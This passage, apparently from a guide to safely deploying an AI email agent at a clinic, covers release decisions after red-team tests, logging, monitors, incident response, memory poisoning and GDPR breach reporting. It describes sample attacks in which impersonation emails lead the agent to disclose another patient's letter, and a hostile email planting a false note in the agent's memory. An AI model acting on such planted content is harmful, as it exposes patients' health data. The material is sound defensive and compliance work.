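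Suppose the 300 known attacks all fail, but three of the testers' 600 adaptive attempts succeed. Each time, a tester posing as a patient asked what his referral letter said about preparing for Thursday's appointment, and the agent's draft quoted Ana Ortega's letter. The search index had returned the closest match from any patient, and the passage had no label for the flow check to use. The clinic changes the index so that the software searches only the sender's letters, and adds the missing labels. The testers rerun the three attacks 20 times each and make 300 new attempts, and all of them fail. The agent now handles 86% of ordinary emails correctly, down from 88%.

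The earlier attempts don't count towards the new result, because the testers made them on a different system. The clinic can claim 300 clean attempts, with all the reservations about independence, and has three options:

| Option | What the agent may do | Main remaining risk | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | Reply, refund and change appointments by itself | A new attack that gets past the software has nothing else to stop it | No time spent on approval |
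| Release with fewer powers | Move appointments through the web form, and draft everything else for approval | An attack that deceives both the software and a clerk | Nearly seven hours of staff time a day |
| Refusal | Nothing | Mistakes by staff, and impostors who deceive them | Staff answer all the mail themselves |

Rough numbers help to compare the first two options. Suppose staff count five emails a month, or 60 a year, from people trying to obtain somebody else's data. If attacks succeed at the upper bound of 1%, full release could lead to 0.6 disclosures a year. If clerks catch 70% of faulty drafts, as they did with the planted refund requests in the earlier example, approval reduces this to 0.18, or about one disclosure every five or six years. Both figures assume that the attackers are no better than the testers. The second also assumes that clerks spot misdirected letters as well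 as they spot faulty refunds, and that an attack which deceives the software is no more likely than usual to deceive a clerk.

Refusing to release the agent also carries risk, since a receptionist can believe a former husband with a plausible story too. The clinic could send 50 of the testers' impersonation emails to its own staff, after telling them that such exercises take place. If staff disclose an invented patient's appointment in three cases, answering the mail by hand is less safe than it seems. But staff would soon notice someone who tried the same trick on them 100 times, an advantage the test wouldn't measure.

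Releasing the agent with fewer powers is the best choice here. The full version saves seven hours a day but exposes patients to a risk they didn't agree to, and the clinic hasn't yet seen how the agent behaves with real mail. Refusing release would be right if one of the first four conditions depended on the model alone, for instance because a vendor's agent worked only with a key to the whole database. Refusal would also be right if the vendor didn't allow attack tests, since the clinic would then have little evidence for its decision.

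The clinic's managing director should sign the decision, because the clinic is the controller and the director can commit it to paying for the safeguards. The head of IT security and the data protection officer advise in writing and record any disagreement. The data protection officer shouldn't sign as the decision-maker, because the GDPR bars the officer from duties that conflict with the role, and an officer who approved the processing would have to supervise their own decision. The testers and the vendor vouch only for their own work.

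The signed document lists the versions tested, the number and kind of attacks, each attack that succeeded and how it was fixed, the agent's permissions, and the remaining risk in numbers that the director can explain to a patient. It also has an expiry date, perhaps six months away. A new model version, tool or data store ends the approval sooner, and the agent goes back to drafting without access to patient records until the clinic has retested it.

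## Detecting, stopping and reporting breaches after release

The clinic's agent now drafts replies to real patients. If a new attack or a faulty update gets past the defences, the clinic needs logs and alarms to detect it. It also needs the logs to work out who was harmed.

### What a log entry should contain

One email can set off a dozen calls to the model, the record system and the payment system, each with its own log. TechNation notes that the joint guide by the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners names "obscure event records" among the risks of agents. The clinic can reduce this risk by giving each email a case number that every system records. An entry for one query might look like this:

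| Field | Entry | What an investigator learns |
|---|---|---|
| Time and case | Tuesday 10:14:07, case 8831 | Which other steps belong to the same email |
| User | Patient K7, with Marta as approver | For whom the agent acted |
| Agent | Billing agent | Which program made the request |
| Permission used | Read one patient's charges, until 10:19 | Whether the access was too wide |
| Data category | Billing | Whether health data were involved |
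| Tool call | List charges for March | What the agent tried to do |
| Destination | Model company | Who received the data |
| Result | Allowed, charges 5107 and 5108 returned | Which data the agent read |
| Software version | Versions of model, instructions and tool | Whether a recent change is to blame |

The software that runs the tool should write the log entry for each call, because the agent's own account may be wrong. The result field needs the most care, because if it contains only "query succeeded", nobody can tell later whose data the agent read. The log should also include refused calls, since a series of blocked queries for other patients' records may be the first sign of an attack.

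AEPD also recommends recording the inputs and the settings that control a model's randomness, so that a controller can reproduce a decision. The clinic may not be able to do this exactly on the model provider's servers, but the recorded inputs still show what information the model received.

### Keeping logs without building a second patient database

A log with the full text of every email would hold 365,000 emails after a year, and the records the agent looked up to answer them. Logs also record how staff work, and the AEPD warns that they can amount to a profile of employees.

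The clinic can reduce the problem by keeping two logs. An event log holds the fields in the table, without free text, for a year. A content log holds prompts and replies for 30 days. Four measures protect them, and some make investigations harder:

- **Redaction.** The software replaces patients' names with codes. If the codes change with each conversation, the clinic has to keep the list that links them to patients for as long as the log, or it won't know whom to warn after a breach.
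- **Separate access.** IT staff can read the event log. Opening the content log takes two people, such as the head of IT security and the data protection officer, and creates an entry of its own.
- **Short retention.** If the clinic discovers a breach after 45 days, the text is gone, but the event log still shows which records the agent opened. When staff suspect an incident, they suspend deletion for the affected cases only.
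- **Tamper protection.** The logs sit on a machine where the agent's keys can't change or delete anything. Each entry includes a digital fingerprint of the one before, so a later alteration breaks the chain. Someone who controls the log machine could recalculate the whole chain, so the clinic copies the latest fingerprint to another system every day.

For components that serve several purposes, such as the language model, AEPD suggests a "no log" policy. The model company would record each request's source and type, and only the clinic would keep the content.

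### Rules, statistics and reviewing models

AEPD wants the supervision of automated processing to be at least as automated as the processing. It suggests alerts for particular events, statistical methods that find unusual behaviour, and agents that watch other agents. These methods catch different failures:

| Method | Example at the clinic | What it does well | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
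| Fixed rule | One case leads to requests for two patients' records | Gives the same result every time, with few false alarms | Finds only what somebody foresaw |
| Anomaly detection | The agent opens 600 records in a day instead of about 400 | Can find failures that nobody foresaw | Flags a busy day in the flu season, and misses one wrong letter |
| Model-based review | A second model asks whether a draft mentions anyone except its recipient | Understands paraphrases | Makes mistakes, and reads the personal data again |

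The clinic should start with fixed rules, because it already knows which outcomes must never happen. Anomaly detection needs several weeks of normal activity for comparison, so it is weakest just after release. A reviewing model is well suited to checking the free text of replies. It should have no tools and return only "pass" or "flag", because it also reads text from strangers.

Advice from the Australian agency ASD (2026) also recommends live monitoring, alerts and a way to halt an agent. AEPD describes "circuit breakers", which stop an agent automatically when it loops endlessly or opens data in bulk.

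### Why most alerts are false

Suppose the clinic adds a detector that flags 95% of hostile emails and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. If one of the day's 1,000 emails is hostile, the average day looks like this:

| | Emails | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Honest | 999 | 9.99 | 989.01 |
| Total | 1,000 | 10.94 | 989.06 |

About 9% of alerts (0.95 / 10.94) are real. The detector wrongly flags only 1% of honest emails, but there are so many of them that the false alarms outnumber the attacks.

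The share of alerts that are real depends heavily on how rare attacks are. With the five hostile emails a month that staff counted in the earlier example, only one alert in 64 would be real. The detector would also miss some attacks, about 18 a year if one hostile email arrived each day.

Checking 11 alerts a day at ten minutes each takes nearly two hours. The clinic can spare that time, but the person checking will see about ten false alarms for each real attack and may start to dismiss every alert. If staff recognise only 70% of the real alerts, as with the planted refund requests, the clinic catches about 67% of hostile emails instead of 95%. The clinic can tune the detector to raise fewer false alarms. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, about half of the alerts would be real, but the detector would probably miss more attacks.

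These figures also limit what the software should do by itself. If it deleted every flagged email or blocked the sender, it would cut off about ten honest patients a day, and one of them might be writing about chest pain. As a milder response, the agent could leave flagged emails alone and pass them to staff, so that a false alarm only delays the patient briefly.

Automatic blocking makes sense for fixed rules that rarely fire by mistake. If one legitimate email in 10,000 triggers the rule on two patients' records, the software can end that session each time and needlessly interrupt work only once every ten days. If the agent tries to export records in bulk, the software should stop the whole agent at once, even at night, because waiting for a person could expose thousands of patients' records.

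### The first hours of an incident

AEPD expects organisations to write down in advance who does what when an agent fails. The clinic's procedure might run in this order:

1. **Stop the agent's actions.** A switch in the software around the model blocks all tool calls. Telling the agent to stop isn't enough, because a deceived model may not obey. Staff leave the machines running, since switching them off could destroy evidence, and answer the mail themselves.
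2. **Revoke its tokens.** Those already issued may work for a few more minutes, so the payment and record systems also refuse the agent by name.
3. **Preserve evidence.** Staff copy the logs, the agent's memory, the search index and the version numbers, and ask the model company to keep its records of the affected calls.
4. **Isolate the memory.** Nobody deletes anything from it yet, but no session can read it or write to it.
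5. **Identify the people affected.** Staff search the event log for every record the agent opened and every destination it used.
6. **Reverse what they can.** They restore appointments and correct records. They can't recall an email, so they ask the recipient to delete it and confirm this in writing.
7. **Restore a clean state.** The clinic reinstalls approved versions, issues new keys, repeats the relevant tests and only then reconnects the agent.

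The clinic should stop the agent before preserving evidence, because the harm continues until the agent stops. If the agent handles 400 emails in a ten-hour day, a 15-minute delay means ten more emails. The clinic should practise the procedure on the test copy and measure the time from the alarm to the agent's last action.

### Why a restart doesn't remove poisoned memory

A restart clears the agent's current prompt but not its long-term memory, which the software stores separately and reads again in the next session. Suppose a faulty update lets the agent save free text, and on 3 March a hostile email causes it to save the note "Staff have confirmed that Mr Ruiz arranges all of Ana Ortega's appointments." After a restart, the agent reads the note and may again draft a reply to Mr Ruiz about Ana Ortega's appointment.

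An instruction to ignore the note works only if the model follows it. AEPD similarly distinguishes switching memory off from prompting the agent to disregard what it has stored. Deleting the note may not be enough either, because the agent may have copied its content into a summary, and the original email is still in the mailbox.

The backup must also predate the note. If the clinic discovers the note on 20 March and restores the backup from 19 March, it restores the note as well. It needs a copy from before 3 March, and then has to add back the legitimate entries made since. This is much easier if each entry records the email it came from, because staff can remove everything derived from the hostile one. If they can't trace the entries, they should start with an empty memory. Patients would then have to repeat their preferences, but that is a minor inconvenience.

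The AEPD also recommends cleaning the agent's memory regularly, including checking for harmful content, deleting unused entries after a set time and searching for stored passwords. It suggests disabling memory for high-risk tasks so that a malicious instruction can't persist.

### When the clinic must report

The GDPR defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to personal data being lost, destroyed, altered, or disclosed or accessed without authorisation. Even without an attacker, a reply sent to the wrong patient or a fault that makes the appointment book unavailable can be a breach.

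Article 33 of the GDPR requires the controller to notify the regulator of a breach without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. Under the EDPB's guidelines, a controller is aware once it has a reasonable degree of certainty that a security incident has compromised personal data. If ten in 11 alerts are false, an alert alone doesn't start the 72-hour period, but the controller has to investigate promptly and can't postpone awareness by leaving alerts unread.

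The notification describes the breach, the approximate numbers of people and records affected, the likely consequences and what the clinic has done in response. The clinic can send what it knows and add the rest later, and it must give reasons if the first report is late. It must also keep an internal record of every breach, including those it doesn't have to report.

A processor must tell the controller without undue delay once it becomes aware of a breach. The GDPR sets no deadline in hours, so the clinic should put one in its contracts, along with a telephone number that somebody always answers. This duty would not oblige a model provider to warn an organisation if the provider handles no data on its behalf, because the provider is then not its processor. Business Standard's *Cert-In advisory on AI calls for tighter cybersecurity controls* (2026) reports that most of the Indian organisations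 that agents entered during testing were unaware of it. Those organisations depended on a model provider to tell them.

Article 34 also requires the clinic to tell the people affected, without undue delay and in plain language, if the breach is likely to put them at high risk. The clinic need not do so if encryption made the data unreadable to whoever obtained them, or if later measures mean the high risk is no longer likely to occur. If individual messages would take disproportionate effort, the clinic can make a public announcement instead.

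Both articles apply whether the clinic's own agent fails or an outsider uses an agent to attack, as in the breach the AEPD announced in September 2026. The EU's NIS 2 directive may also require a clinic with 50 or more staff to send its national cybersecurity authority an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours.

### What the Digital Omnibus would change

The Council's negotiating position of October 2026 would relax these rules. Organisations would notify the regulator only of breaches likely to cause a high risk, within 96 hours, through a national contact point that also takes reports under other EU laws (Cornelißen, 2026, *Daten-Omnibus*). The Commission had wanted a single contact point for the whole EU. The EU's data protection authorities supported the higher threshold and the longer deadline in February 2026, according to *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach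 Deadline*, a page by the security vendor Bright Defense.

The proposal is not yet law. DiarioSabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026) notes that no obligation has changed, and *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* reports that the European Parliament should agree its position in February 2027, before negotiations begin. The clinic therefore plans for the current 72-hour deadline. Even under the proposal, it would probably have to report a breach that disclosed health data to strangers.

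### A breach at the clinic, hour by hour

Suppose an outside company hosts the search index for patients' letters and is therefore a processor. On Monday it installs an update that no longer limits searches to the sender's own letters. The update also labels every passage with the sender's patient number, so the flow check lets other patients' letters through.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Monday 08:00 | The faulty update goes live. The tool's description stays the same, so its fingerprint still matches |
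| Monday 15:00 | A clerk notices another patient's name in a draft, deletes it and tells nobody |
| Tuesday 12:00 | The index company discovers the fault |
| Tuesday 15:20 | A patient phones to say that a reply quoted someone else's referral letter |
| Tuesday 16:00 | Staff compare the reply with the letter and confirm the disclosure. The 72 hours begin |
| Tuesday 16:05 | The clinic stops the agent, then revokes its tokens and copies the logs and the index |
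| Wednesday 10:00 | The index company reports the fault to the clinic |
| Wednesday 17:00 | Staff finish tracing the letters |
| Thursday 11:00 | The clinic notifies the regulator, 43 hours after becoming aware |
| Thursday afternoon | A doctor phones the patients whose letters went to strangers |
| Friday 16:00 | The deadline for the notification |

The event log includes document numbers, so staff can look up whose letter each one is. The agent searched for letters 180 times, and 31 searches returned another patient's letter. In 21 cases the draft didn't use it, in one the clerk deleted it, and in nine the reply went out. The clinic treats those nine as high-risk because strangers now know something about each patient's health. It phones the nine patients because relatives may read their email. The other 22 letters reached only the clinic's staff and its contractors, so the clinic describes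 them in its report to the regulator but probably doesn't have to inform the patients.

The clerk's correction could have stopped the agent a day earlier, so staff need a one-click button for reporting wrong drafts. The index company waited 22 hours before telling the clinic, which would be hard to defend as "without undue delay".

### When the logs can't show whose records were read

If the event log had stored only the patient number that the index supplied, it would have shown 180 patients' own letters and no breach, because that number was wrong in every faulty search.

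The clinic could still narrow down the damage. The sent mail contains every reply, so staff could find the nine disclosures by reading the replies that followed a letter search. Repeating the 180 searches on the preserved copy of the index would probably find most of the other 22. If each search returns one passage, the total can't exceed 180 letters. The clinic would give the regulator the nine confirmed cases, the upper limit and the reason for the uncertainty.

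An intruder with a stolen key would be a harder problem. Suppose the database log shows a 20-minute connection from an unknown machine but not which records it read, and the firewall shows that 3 megabytes left the clinic. If an average record takes up 50 kilobytes, that is about 60 records, or 300 if the thief compressed them to a fifth of their size. The clinic then knows roughly how many patients are affected but not which ones. A missing log entry doesn't show that a record is safe, so the clinic should warn all 40,000 patients. At €1 a letter, this would cost €40,000, and at least 39,700 people would worry about a theft that didn't involve them. Logging the record numbers would have cost almost nothing and let the clinic warn only the patients affected.

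### Changes that require new tests

The faulty index passed every test before release, and then its supplier changed it. AEPD advises controllers to decide for themselves when updates go live and to keep the means to return to an earlier version. It also warns that suppliers may alter their terms, or the service itself, without notice. The clinic's rules for retesting might be:

| Change | Example | What to repeat before it goes live |
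|---|---|---|
| Model | The model company retires the current version | Everything, including new adaptive attacks |
| Prompt | Staff add an instruction about refunds | Ordinary emails and known attacks |
| Tool | The index company installs an update | Access tests, a search for planted letters, and a check of the log entries |
| Permission | Refunds no longer need approval | Access tests, attacks aimed at refunds, and the impact assessment |
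| Data source | The agent can read laboratory results | The map, the disclosure and erasure tests, and the impact assessment |
| Supplier terms | The model company starts to keep prompts for 90 days | Contracts, settings, notices and the erasure test |

Some changes arrive unannounced, so the clinic also needs tests at fixed times. GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence* lists regular attack exercises among the agency's recommendations without giving an interval. A reasonable schedule for the clinic would be:

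- **Every hour:** one invented patient's account searches for another's letter on the live index. This would have revealed the fault on Monday morning.
- **Every week:** the test copy handles 100 invented emails with agreed correct outcomes. AEPD calls this "golden testing".
- **Every month:** staff review planted faulty drafts, and someone compares suppliers' terms with the saved versions.
- **Every three months:** the team runs 500 ordinary emails and all known attacks, and practises stopping and restoring the agent.
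- **Every six months:** independent testers write new attacks, and the director decides again whether to approve the agent.

If the share of emails handled correctly falls from 86% to 80% between two runs of 500 emails, chance alone would produce a difference this large only about once in 100 comparisons. With 100 emails in each run, the same drop could easily be due to chance, so a poor weekly result is a reason to run the larger set early.

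### Turning incidents into permanent tests

After each incident, the clinic adds a test that would have caught it:

1. A tester recreates the failure with invented patients. Here, patient A's letter contains a phrase that appears nowhere else, and patient B asks a question that resembles it.
2. The tester runs it on the faulty version and confirms that it fails. If it passes there, it isn't testing the right thing.
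3. The clinic repairs the fault, and the tester runs the test 20 times.
4. The tester adds variants, such as a question in Polish or two patients with the same surname.
5. The test joins the set that the team runs after every relevant change, with a note of the incident behind it.

The test should fail as soon as patient A's phrase appears in the search result, even if the reply leaves it out. A second test checks that the log entry contains the correct document number. Near misses should get tests too, including the draft the clerk corrected on Monday.

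Over the years, this collection will come to reflect the clinic's own weaknesses better than any public benchmark. It will also become easier to pass, like any known set of attacks, so the independent testers should write new attacks before looking at it.
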